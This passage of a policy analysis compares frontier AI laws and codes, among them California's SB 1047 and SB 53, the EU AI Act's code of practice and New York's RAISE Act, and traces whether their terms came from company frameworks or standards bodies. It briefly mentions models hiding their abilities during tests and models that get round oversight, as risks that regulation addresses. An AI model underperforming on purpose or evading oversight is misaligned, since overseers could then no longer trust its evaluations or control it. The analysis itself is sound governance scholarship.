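| The state agency, when updating the computing thresholds | Reflect widely accepted national and international standards, and take similar federal thresholds into account |
| The state agency, when writing binding audit rules | Take relevant standards into account, including those of self-regulatory bodies, and at a minimum be consistent with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and NIST |
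| The state agency, when issuing guidance on preventing critical harm | At a minimum, be consistent with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and NIST |

The state would therefore have had a stricter duty than the companies. A developer could have considered NIST's guidance and then departed from it, but the agency could not have issued audit rules that contradicted it. In practice this would have constrained the agency little, because NIST's general framework sets no risk tolerance and its first draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models appeared only a month before the legislature's final votes.

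### The argument that the bill codified commitments

By August, Wiener was emphasising the companies' own promises. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, his office quoted him calling the bill a "light touch, commonsense measure that codifies commitments" the largest AI companies had already made voluntarily. He had mentioned the same commitments in February, alongside NIST's consortium.

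Legislative staff had already argued that the bill's requirements resembled what developers had promised or claimed to do. The Senate Judiciary Committee described the companies' July 2023 promises to the White House on testing and protecting model weights, and concluded that the companies the bill would regulate had committed to similar safeguards. It also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had told the US Senate that it was vital for companies to test their models before release and publish the results. The Assembly committee wrote that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines, as well as procedures that developers "already claim to implement".

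The claim was accurate for testing and securing model weights and, after the Seoul commitments in May, largely accurate for publishing a safety framework. It was less accurate for the bill as a whole, because the companies had not agreed that a state could sue them for breaking their promises.

The argument was useful to Wiener because a coalition of trade associations had told the Senate committee that the bill "introduces novel concepts and standards", giving the assessment of hazardous capabilities as an example. Wiener could answer that he had modelled the bill's duties on practices that leading developers had pioneered. This answer is easier to give when a bill uses the companies' own terms, because a legislator can compare its text with theirs. If Wiener had written the same duties in terms of risk criteria and residual risk, he would first have had to explain that they matched the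 companies' practices.

It also made opposition awkward for Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments but opposed the bill. They could hardly argue that testing for catastrophic risks was unreasonable in itself. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the developers' main objection as being that the bill would regulate how companies develop models instead of the harm people do with them. OpenAI added that national security was a federal matter. Both objections would have applied whatever terms the drafters had chosen.

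The final bill used few of the companies' own terms, so the argument rested mostly on similar duties. The committee still saw some value in matching the industry's wording. In June, Wiener agreed to keep working on bringing the terminology "in line with industry standards, without affecting the overall impact of the bill". "Industry standards" could mean either technical standards or the industry's usual language, but either way the committee thought it could change the bill's words without changing its main duties.

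### Duties that companies had not accepted

The bill went beyond company practice mainly by letting the state's attorney general challenge a developer's decisions in court. It would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for purposes other than training, evaluation or legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm. Company policies contain similar promises, but each company decides for itself whether it has met them.

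If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations. The attorney general could also have sought damages and court orders. Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

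The bill also required developers to be able to shut their models down and to describe in advance when they would do so. Like company policies, it let the developer set those conditions, but it required the developer to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued that other developers would be unlikely to build on models that somebody might switch off. Supporters of openly released models shared this worry, although legislators had limited the shutdown requirement to models and copies under the developer's control.

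The state's role in the bill shrank during the summer. The June version created a Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board, to accredit auditors and review companies' compliance certificates. In August legislators dropped the division but kept a board, now with nine members, to approve the Government Operations Agency's rules and guidance. They also removed criminal penalties for lying to the state in compliance statements (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, Fortune).

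The companies' reactions suggest they cared more about these duties than about the vocabulary. By the end of June legislators had removed the terms that opponents had criticised as novel or unclear, including hazardous capability, covered guidance and the limited duty exemption, but Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed the bill in August. Anthropic had objected that the attorney general could sue for negligence before any disaster. After legislators narrowed enforcement and made other changes, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

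The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" is a partial exception, because it changed the developer's duty as well as the wording. According to Kohler, some advocates of stronger regulation thought it helped weaken the bill. But the dispute was about how much a developer had to prove, and legislators settled it with a term from general liability law that neither AI companies nor standards bodies had written.

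### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill but wrote in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that bad actors should face clear and enforceable consequences. In a passage reproduced on Vote Smart, he added that California might be right to act alone, especially if Congress did not act. He wanted any such rules to follow from an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, and to keep pace with the technology.

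The bill included ways to keep pace with the technology. It required developers to review their protocols every year and the state agency to update the computing thresholds annually from 2027. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi replied that the bill's main effect would have been to make companies choose, publish and follow safety protocols, which Newsom said he wanted. A company can rewrite its protocol whenever the technology changes, much faster than standards bodies revise their documents, so a governor who prioritizes keeping pace has a reason to leave the details in company documents.

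Newsom's point was stronger against the bill's scope. The agency could change the computing thresholds, but only the legislature could change the $100 million cost requirement, apart from annual inflation adjustments. If training became cheaper, the bill could have missed a dangerous model that cost less than that to train. The Assembly committee had acknowledged this in June. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), Newsom warned that targeting only large and expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". The Chamber of Commerce had similarly argued in April that smaller models could present much greater risks than larger ones.

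Wiener had defended the computing threshold as the point at which developers should start testing. He argued that a model's average performance improves fairly predictably with the computing power used to train it, so testing was prudent for models larger than any that existed. On this reasoning, size determines only which models need a closer look, and a developer can still find that a large model is safe to release. However, developers of harmless large models also have to do the testing and paperwork.

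The Decoder's *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security* reports Newsom's further objection that the bill ignored whether a system works in a risky setting, helps make critical decisions or handles sensitive data. He thought it imposed strict standards on even basic functions if a large system performed them.

This comes close to the standards vocabulary, which covers a system's purpose and setting. Newsom's three examples fit a program that helps doctors with diagnoses. They fit the pathogen risk less well, because a novice could get dangerous help from an ordinary chatbot that makes no important decisions and handles no sensitive data. A law limited to high-risk settings could miss that chatbot.

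Under SB 1047, a developer could have taken safeguards into account when testing a model, and whether a risk was unreasonable could have depended on who had access. But the duties to write a protocol, hire auditors and prepare for a shutdown would have applied to every covered model, including one offered only for summarising contracts.

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group to propose a different framework for frontier models, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

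## The European Union: a code of practice in place of missing standards, 2023–2026

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, was already the kind of law Newsom had wanted, with rules that depend on where an AI system is used and what it decides. It places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, which it largely identifies by their use, such as assessing who can get a loan. EU product law also relies on technical standards far more than SB 1047 did. European legislators can hardly have overlooked standards, so the EU is a good test of the claim that lawmakers used developers' terms because no suitable standards existed.

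### How the AI Act uses standards

In EU product law, legislators set essential requirements and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. For high-risk AI systems, the requirements include risk management, suitable training data and cybersecurity. The European Commission asks two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards that explain how to meet them. Companies do not have to follow these standards, but those that do get a presumption of conformity: authorities assume they comply with the requirements the standards cover. Other companies have to demonstrate compliance in their own way.

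Standards can also determine whether a manufacturer needs an outside body to assess its product. Some product laws let a manufacturer do the assessment itself if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps this option only if it also applies AI standards, or common specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all of the Act's requirements for such systems.

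The standards were late. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver them by April 2025, and the first high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for listed uses, such as credit scoring, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028. Legislators wrote in its recitals, the introductory passages that explain a law, that delays to standards, guidance and the appointment of national authorities had put the start of the duties at risk and could raise costs significantly.

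An earlier version would have tied the start of the duties to the standards. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, a transition period would have begun once harmonised standards and common specifications were in place, with 2 December 2027 as the latest possible start date for the listed uses. Legislators instead made that the only start date, so the duties will begin then whether or not the standards are ready.

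### Late rules for general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the Council, which represents national governments, suggested that a later Commission decision extend the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. The European Parliament preferred separate duties for "foundation models", and delayed only one of them, on environmental impact, until a harmonised standard existed.

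The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for providers of those that pose "systemic risk". These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act therefore already required model evaluation before anyone began drafting the code.

Legislators chose the term "systemic risk" for these models, and EU law had already used it in 2022 for risks from very large online platforms. But the Act's definition is close to the idea of frontier AI. A systemic risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The British government had defined frontier AI in almost the same way before the Bletchley summit. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through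 harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American figure. This threshold covered all frontier models in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

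Article 55 lets these companies rely on a code of practice to show that they comply until a harmonised standard is published. Following the standard then gives them a presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers their duties. Companies that use neither must show the Commission that they have other adequate means of compliance. Article 53 makes similar arrangements for general-purpose models as a whole.

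A standard would have more legal force than a code. In a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, legislators called codes of practice a "central tool" for compliance, but expected harmonised standards to follow once the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had checked that the standards were suitable. The original Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, also let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. Legislators removed that power in the Omnibus, reasoning that codes have limited legal effect and confer no presumption of conformity.

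### Who wrote the code

The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for codes of practice. The Commission published the final code on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the code's safety and security chapter might influence what the rest of the world expects of frontier developers.

Nine independent experts had led the drafting of that chapter for nine months. The three chairs were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald and a former member of the European Parliament, Marietje Schaake. One of the six vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung, was a lead author of the July 2023 paper that defined frontier AI. He and Bengio had also co-written the May 2023 paper on dangerous-capability evaluations. Another vice-chair, Marta Ziosi, led the studies of how company frameworks compare with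 ISO standards. The drafters therefore included people who had helped create the developers' terms and someone who knew the standards bodies' terms well, which probably helps explain why they used both. They did not publish who proposed which terms.

Article 56 of the law also lets the AI Office invite all providers of general-purpose models, along with national authorities, to take part in drawing up codes. Civil society, academics and other interested parties "may support the process". The article does not name standards bodies in either group, although the AI Office must encourage updates to codes as standards emerge.

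The drafters collected companies' views through a survey and workshops, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The draft, published in March, contained 16 commitments on systemic risk and dropped the performance indicators that the Act suggests. The final version has ten such commitments, but it is not necessarily weaker, since drafters can merge commitments without removing duties.

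It is harder to tell which changes companies obtained. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had taken account of feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts and had made "difficult trade-offs". They did not list the companies' requests or say which ones they had accepted.

Mandatory outside testing was controversial in Europe, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, and the Act does not require it. The final code does, with two exceptions. A company can skip outside testing if its model is as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

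The drafters let the companies decide what level of risk was acceptable. The legal news service Lexis+ reported that an earlier draft asked each provider to define its own criteria for deciding when safeguards had made a risk acceptable. The final code kept this arrangement.

### Where the code's words came from

The table sorts the main terms in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) by their likely origin, judged mainly by similarities with earlier texts.

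| Term in the code | Meaning | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | The company's document on how it assesses and reduces systemic risks | Company policies and the Seoul commitments |
| Model evaluations | Tests of what a model can do and tends to do, including attempts to get round its safeguards | Developers and the researchers who worked with them |
| Systemic risk tiers | Levels, defined at least by capability, that call for particular safeguards | Companies' capability thresholds, under a new name |
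| Systemic risk acceptance criteria | The company's rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable | Standards on risk management |
| Identification, analysis and acceptance determination | The steps of an assessment, which the company repeats after adding safeguards | ISO's sequence of risk identification, analysis and evaluation |
| Safety margin | An allowance for errors in the assessment and for later changes | Engineering, though Anthropic's 2023 policy also had one |
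| Post-market monitoring, withdrawal and recall | Watching a model after release, and taking it back if necessary | EU product law |
| Systemic risk | Large-scale risk specific to the most capable models | The EU's legislators |

The drafters rarely explained their choice of words. One exception was "risk modelling", which means working out how a harm could come about. They wrote in their glossary that people often call this "threat modelling", and that they avoided that phrase because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

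The code's definition of risk management draws more on standards. ISO 31000 defines risk management as coordinated activities to direct and control an organisation with regard to risk. The code defines systemic risk management as "coordinated processes and measures to direct an organisation with regard to systemic risk". But the drafters kept the companies' word "mitigation" where ISO 31000 uses "treatment".

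Every company that signs the code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. These resemble the risks in company policies and roughly match the four areas in OpenAI's first framework. Companies must also search for other systemic risks, using a structured process and a long list of examples that includes threats to privacy, democracy and the environment.

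For the four named risks, companies must define tiers by what a model can do. They can add other measures, such as risk estimates, but cannot use them in place of these tiers. They can choose different criteria only for other risks, and only where tiers are unsuitable. European drafters made capability thresholds compulsory, whereas the Seoul commitments had let companies choose what to measure.

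The drafters could have based the code's tiers on the harm AI systems are expected to cause. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group, described tiers of this kind. The drafters may have preferred capabilities because the code requires tiers to be measurable, and capabilities are easier to measure than expected harm.

### The pathogen risk under the code

Suppose again that a company worries its model might help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Biological weapons are among the four named risks, so the company must assess this one. It first writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. Then it gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as from past incidents and interviews with experts.

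Next the company tests the model. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out its abilities as the attackers in the company's scenarios, and they need access to a version with as few safeguards as possible. They should also guard against the model hiding its abilities during tests. The drafters suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. The company uses the results, along with its analysis of how an attack might unfold, to estimate the probability and severity of harm.

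The company then compares the risk with its tiers and other criteria, and adds a safety margin. The margin must allow for the chance that the model improves after the assessment, that testers missed some of its abilities, or that attackers get round the safeguards. If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

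Before release, the company explains its decision in a report to the AI Office. It must justify in detail why the risk is acceptable, describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and compare the risk with and without safeguards. The report resembles a safety case, but the company does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model.

This procedure addresses much of what Campos objected to in October 2023. Companies must now consider likelihood, look for risks beyond a preset list and reassess risks after adding safeguards. But they can still express likelihood in words, and one of the code's examples, "probability: unlikely", uses a word that Campos had criticised in Anthropic's policy.

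Two companies could also set different tiers for the pathogen risk and accept different levels of danger. Both would have to justify their choices, and the AI Office could compare their full frameworks. The public would see less, since companies need to publish only summaries, and only when doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Industry practice still matters under the code, even where a company's own framework does not settle the question. The code defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a poor method could count as best practice if the whole industry accepted it. To limit this problem, the code requires the "state of the art" for many tasks, defined as going beyond best practice to the forefront of research, governance and technology.

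International standards have a smaller role. Companies "may be able to rely on" them where they cover the same ground as the code. When companies describe how they protect a model, they must explain how far their measures match relevant standards or other guidance. As an example of such guidance, the drafters cite a report on securing model weights by RAND, an American research organisation.

### What missing standards explain

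Independent experts finished the code in nine months, while the high-risk standards were still unavailable more than three years after the Commission had asked for them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the standards, because CEN and CENELEC had to reach agreement among national standards bodies and cover many kinds of products and uses. A harmonised standard also has more legal force than a voluntary code.

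The timing explains why the EU needed something other than a standard. The duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, and legislators had provided in advance for companies to use a code until a standard was ready. But the timing does not explain all of the code's wording. ISO's general terms for risk management were available, and the drafters used them for the steps of the assessment. They still took the companies' safety framework as the main document and capabilities as the main measure, even though the EU's legal system prefers standards.

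Part of the reason may be that the Act required the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when encouraging codes. When drafting began in autumn 2024, the most relevant ones were the G7's Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments, and only the Seoul commitments called for thresholds. The drafters' backgrounds probably mattered too.

The European code can also change how companies write their policies. In August 2025 METR published a template for a safety framework, based mainly on the code and partly on what existing company policies have in common (METR, 2025). The template's sections on risk identification, risk analysis and risk acceptance follow the code. A company that used the template outside Europe would bring terms from risk-management standards into its own policy.

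A harmonised standard may eventually replace the code. In the Omnibus, legislators told the Commission to request further standards for high-risk AI in products that must also meet other EU rules. But the recitals do not mention a standard for general-purpose models, so they do not show whether one was being developed in 2026.

The chairs and vice-chairs called their chapter a possible "starting point for global standards". They also wanted the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates. If standards bodies start from the code, their first standard for frontier models will probably define risk partly by capability tiers, which came from the companies.

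## SB 53, the RAISE Act and the laws that followed, 2025–2026

The working group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 finished its report on 17 June 2025, about three weeks before the Commission published the European code. Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's three leaders, had criticised SB 1047's shutdown rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) set out principles for legislators without endorsing or opposing any bill. Senator Wiener drew on those principles for SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

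SB 53 is much narrower than SB 1047. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

### What the California Report made of company frameworks

Bommasani and colleagues recommended a "trust but verify" approach. They argued that developers know more than anyone else about their models, so the state should make them publish what they know and let outsiders check it. They cited as warnings tobacco and oil companies, whose own research had found evidence of harm while they told the public something else.

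Company frameworks suited this approach because they already existed. Bommasani and colleagues noted that many AI companies had published frameworks with thresholds that trigger safety measures, and that only time would show whether the companies would be accountable for them. Bommasani and colleagues wanted policy to give developers reasons to follow through on their frameworks, and wrote much less about what a good framework should contain.

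They also used the frameworks as evidence that the risks had grown since the veto, quoting companies on how close their models were to the companies' own thresholds. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early warning level for cyberattacks. OpenAI expected its models to cross its "high" threshold for biological threats soon. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. A legislator looking for signs of danger in 2025 therefore found them already expressed in developers' terms. The companies' documents contained little on likelihood, as Ziosi and colleagues found that year, so there was much less about it to quote.

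The California Report mentions safety cases only briefly. It argues that transparency about the safety cases developers use would make clear how they justify their decisions. The report therefore treats a safety case as another public disclosure, with no regulator who could reject it.

Bommasani and colleagues thought the voluntary commitments of the White House, the G7 and the Seoul summit pointed in the right direction but left gaps. They cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on how much they disclosed. The developers averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about measures against them.

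They praised California's building code, which limits the height of a household stair to 7.5 inches, as a case where trial and error had produced very prescriptive rules without stopping builders from building houses. For AI, they found evaluation methods "nascent and ad hoc", with no common standard for measuring how much a model adds to a person's abilities. They still wanted policymakers to develop clear standards for what companies publish.

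Bommasani and colleagues made two practical points that favoured the companies' existing documents. Companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use, so publishing it costs them little. And under the First Amendment, American courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the duty is not unduly burdensome. A company's description of its own procedures probably meets that test more easily than a verdict, on a scale set by the state, about whether its model is acceptably safe. Bommasani and colleagues did not apply the First Amendment point to the choice of vocabulary, but a cautious drafter could have.

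The reviewers of the March draft included Markus Anderljung and Yoshua Bengio, who were also drafting the European code. None of the listed reviewers gave a standards body as an affiliation. Anthropic welcomed the draft and said many of its recommendations reflected industry best practices that the company already followed.

### SB 53 from July to September 2025

Two analyses by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection record how the bill changed. The first, *SB 53* (2025), accompanied a hearing on 16 July, and the second accompanied one on 11 September, after further amendments.

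| | Text of 8 July | Amendments agreed for the 16 July hearing | Text of 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's document | Safety and security protocol, "in specific detail" | The same, with capability thresholds added | Frontier AI framework, describing how the company "approaches" ten subjects |
| Dangerous capability | A defined term | A defined term, for which companies must set thresholds | No longer a separate term; its contents moved into "catastrophic risk" |
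| Catastrophic risk | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50, or over $1 billion | More than 50, or over $1 billion, from a single incident |
| Companies covered | Those that trained a model with over 10^26 operations | Only those that also have over $100 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million for the main duties; lighter duties for the rest |
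| Independent audits | None | Every year from 2030 | None |
| First time a model reaches a threshold | No report | Report to the attorney general | No report |

The July amendments contain the clearest evidence that American drafters took a term from the companies. The 8 July text required companies to describe their tests and safeguards but did not mention thresholds. The committee thought this might not reveal enough about what models can do. It quoted the same passages from Google and OpenAI that Bommasani and colleagues had used, noted that thresholds were "ubiquitous throughout the foundation model ecosystem", and had the bill's author add them. The committee also gave its own reason, that outside experts could test a model against a published threshold and see whether the company had reported accurately.

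In September the drafters folded "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, much as legislators had removed "hazardous capability" from SB 1047 a year earlier. The change also narrowed the bill's coverage of cyberattacks. In July the list of dangerous capabilities included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The September definition covered only a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. A model that helps a criminal group plan a cyberattack on a power grid fits the July wording but seems to fall outside the September wording. The definition still covered help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including the pathogen risk.

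The term "frontier AI framework" replaced "safety and security protocol", which SB 1047 had used. The new name matches the title of a policy Meta published in February 2025, although the committee did not give a source for the name. Companies also no longer had to describe their procedures "in specific detail", only how they approached each subject. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups thanked Wiener for this amendment.

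The audit requirement stayed in the bill for less than two months. In July the committee had compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. It set a start date of 2030 so that a market of auditors could develop. Auditors would have checked whether a company followed its protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to support conclusions about the company's safety practices. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis lists the removal of the requirement among several changes made to meet opponents' concerns, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

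The Chamber and its allies still wanted more amendments. In the letter the committee reprinted, they argued that a small company such as China's DeepSeek could build a dangerous model and escape the main duties, that the penalties punished paperwork errors, and that the reporting deadlines were too rigid. They did not object to thresholds or the idea of a framework.

### What the order of events proves about Anthropic

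Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025) reported that Anthropic proposed a transparency law for frontier developers on 7 July 2025. The law would apply only to the largest developers, identified by measures such as computing power and annual revenue (for example, $100 million). Each would publish a "Secure Development Framework" explaining how it assesses major risks. Anthropic argued against "rigid government-imposed standards" because evaluation methods become outdated within months.

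In *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, Anthropic described this framework as similar to its own Responsible Scaling Policy and to the policies of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. It thought a law would standardise good practices "without setting them in stone" and stop companies from withdrawing disclosures they were making voluntarily.

The version of SB 53 that required a published safety protocol came out the day after Anthropic's blog post, too soon for the post to have prompted it. Wiener could have known of Anthropic's views earlier, since companies often talk to legislators, but the requirement had older sources. SB 1047 had included a safety and security protocol since early 2024, the Seoul signatories had promised to publish frameworks in May of that year, and New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, with a similar protocol, in June 2025.

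The dates do show Anthropic's influence on one provision, the $100 million revenue test. The committee added it on 16 July and cited Anthropic's proposal as a place where that figure had recently appeared. Legislators raised the figure to $500 million in September, around the time they removed the audit requirement.

Anthropic endorsed the September text. It wrote to the committee that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and it contrasted the bill's disclosure duties with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The letter fits two motives equally well, so it is not evidence for one over the other. A company gains when the law requires what it already does. Anthropic also said that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and a company that expects to keep its own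 programme has reason to want its rivals bound by law too.

In the press release *What They Are Saying*, Senator Scott Wiener's office again presented the duties as promises the companies had made, claiming that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". This was a fairer description of SB 53 than of SB 1047, because SB 53 does not let the state second-guess a company's decision to release a model.

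### Where the ten duties came from

A large frontier developer must describe how it approaches ten subjects. The origins given below are inferred from similarities with earlier texts, except for the thresholds, which the committee explained.

| What the framework must cover | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices | Standards language; SB 1047 had a duty to consider such guidance, and the Seoul signatories promised to take international standards into account |
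| Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the company assesses them | Company frameworks, which the committee quoted |
| Mitigations based on those assessments | Company frameworks and the Seoul commitments |
| Reviewing the assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company | Company frameworks and Seoul; similar to the standards bodies' step of judging the risk left after treatment |
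| Using third parties to assess risks and mitigations | The California Report, and more loosely Seoul |
| Updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs new disclosures | Company policies and SB 1047's annual review |
| Protecting unreleased model weights | The White House commitments of 2023 and company policies |
| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | The drafters, following the California Report on incident reporting |
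| Internal governance to make sure the company does all this | Seoul; also close to the Govern function in NIST's framework |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models, including models that get round oversight | The California Report, which quoted companies' tests for such behaviour |

The second, third and fourth duties repeat the basic sequence of a scaling policy, but the drafters added a constraint that the companies had not chosen, a lower bar for what counts as catastrophic. Anthropic's 2023 policy concerned risks of thousands of deaths, while the law counts a risk as catastrophic above 50 deaths or serious injuries. A company whose thresholds cover only much larger disasters would have to extend them, or explain why models below them pose no risk of a smaller catastrophe.

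Under the law, a risk has to be "foreseeable and material". The law does not set a probability, and the company initially decides what the phrase means.

### The standards clause

The clause on standards was not in the 8 July text, but by September it was first in the list of ten subjects. It names no standard and does not require a company to conform to one. The committee wrote in its synopsis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

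Other readers have made the duty sound stronger. When Newsom signed the bill, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) summarised the whole framework duty as describing how the company "has incorporated" standards and best practices, and did not mention thresholds. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists "alignment" with national and international standards among the contents of a framework, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says frameworks "must show alignment" with them. The official digest that CalMatters reproduces is closer to the statute and refers to a company describing how it "approaches" incorporating standards.

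The difference would matter in court, because on the stronger reading a company that ignored every relevant standard would break the law. On the weaker reading, it could comply by writing that it had looked at the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, found them too general for its purposes, and relied on its own methods. The statute's word "approaches" favours the weaker reading. A prosecutor might argue that a company cannot describe how it incorporates standards it has left out, but would then have to say which standard the company should have used.

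The phrase "industry-consensus best practices" widens the choice further. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' trade group, publishes briefs on thresholds and frameworks. A company could reasonably cite one of these as its industry's consensus, and a clause written in the language of standards would then refer to the developers' own guidance.

A standard can still acquire legal force indirectly through the clause, because a company must comply with its own framework and must not make materially false statements about doing so. If it writes that it runs its risk process in accordance with ISO/IEC 42001, the attorney general can hold it to that statement, although the legislature never required the standard. A careful company lawyer will therefore advise saying as little as possible. The clause also covers documents that did not exist in 2025. If a standards body publishes a detailed standard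 for frontier models, companies will have to describe how they deal with it, even if the law is not amended.

### Making a company follow its own document

Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The words "comply with" make the company's promises legal duties. If it doesn't follow the framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. The law creates no new liability for harm that a model causes.

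In the pathogen example, a company might set its threshold at substantial help to a novice, promise to test each new model with volunteers before release, and promise stricter safeguards for any model that crosses the threshold. It would then break the law if it released a model without running the test, or if it found that a model crossed the threshold and released it without the safeguards. The law also requires it to publish summaries of its assessments and their results with each release, so outsiders have a chance of noticing violations.

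A company that sets its threshold far too high, follows it and releases a dangerous model may have complied in full with SB 53. The same is true if the test it describes is poor. SB 1047 would have let a court consider whether a company's protocol was inferior to its competitors'. SB 53 only encourages companies to match or exceed industry best practice in what they disclose.

A company can also change its framework, which it must review at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. No official has to approve the change or the justification. Because the 30 days run from the change, a company could loosen a threshold and release a model under the new version before anyone outside the company had read it.

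This arrangement rewards vagueness. It is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to pause if a model scores above 60% on a named test than a promise to take "appropriate" measures for models with "significant" abilities. Legislators added to the problem when they dropped the requirement for specific detail. But customers, journalists and other governments also read these documents, and a vague framework is embarrassing when competitors publish better ones.

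*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, published in November 2025 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed letting federal agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the results. It suggested that these standards could identify best practices "emerging from industry commitments", including minimum safety measures. Even critics who wanted binding standards therefore expected some of the content to come from company policies.

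### New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred it to SB 53 because it required reasonable safety protocols and barred companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Under that text, a company could follow its own protocol and still break the law.

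Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Her office said the amended act built on California's framework and gave the two states a common benchmark. It also announced that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which oversees banks and insurers, would assess large developers.

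| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's document | Published frontier AI framework | Published safety and security protocol | Published framework on California's model |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
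| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat offences | $1 million, then $3 million |

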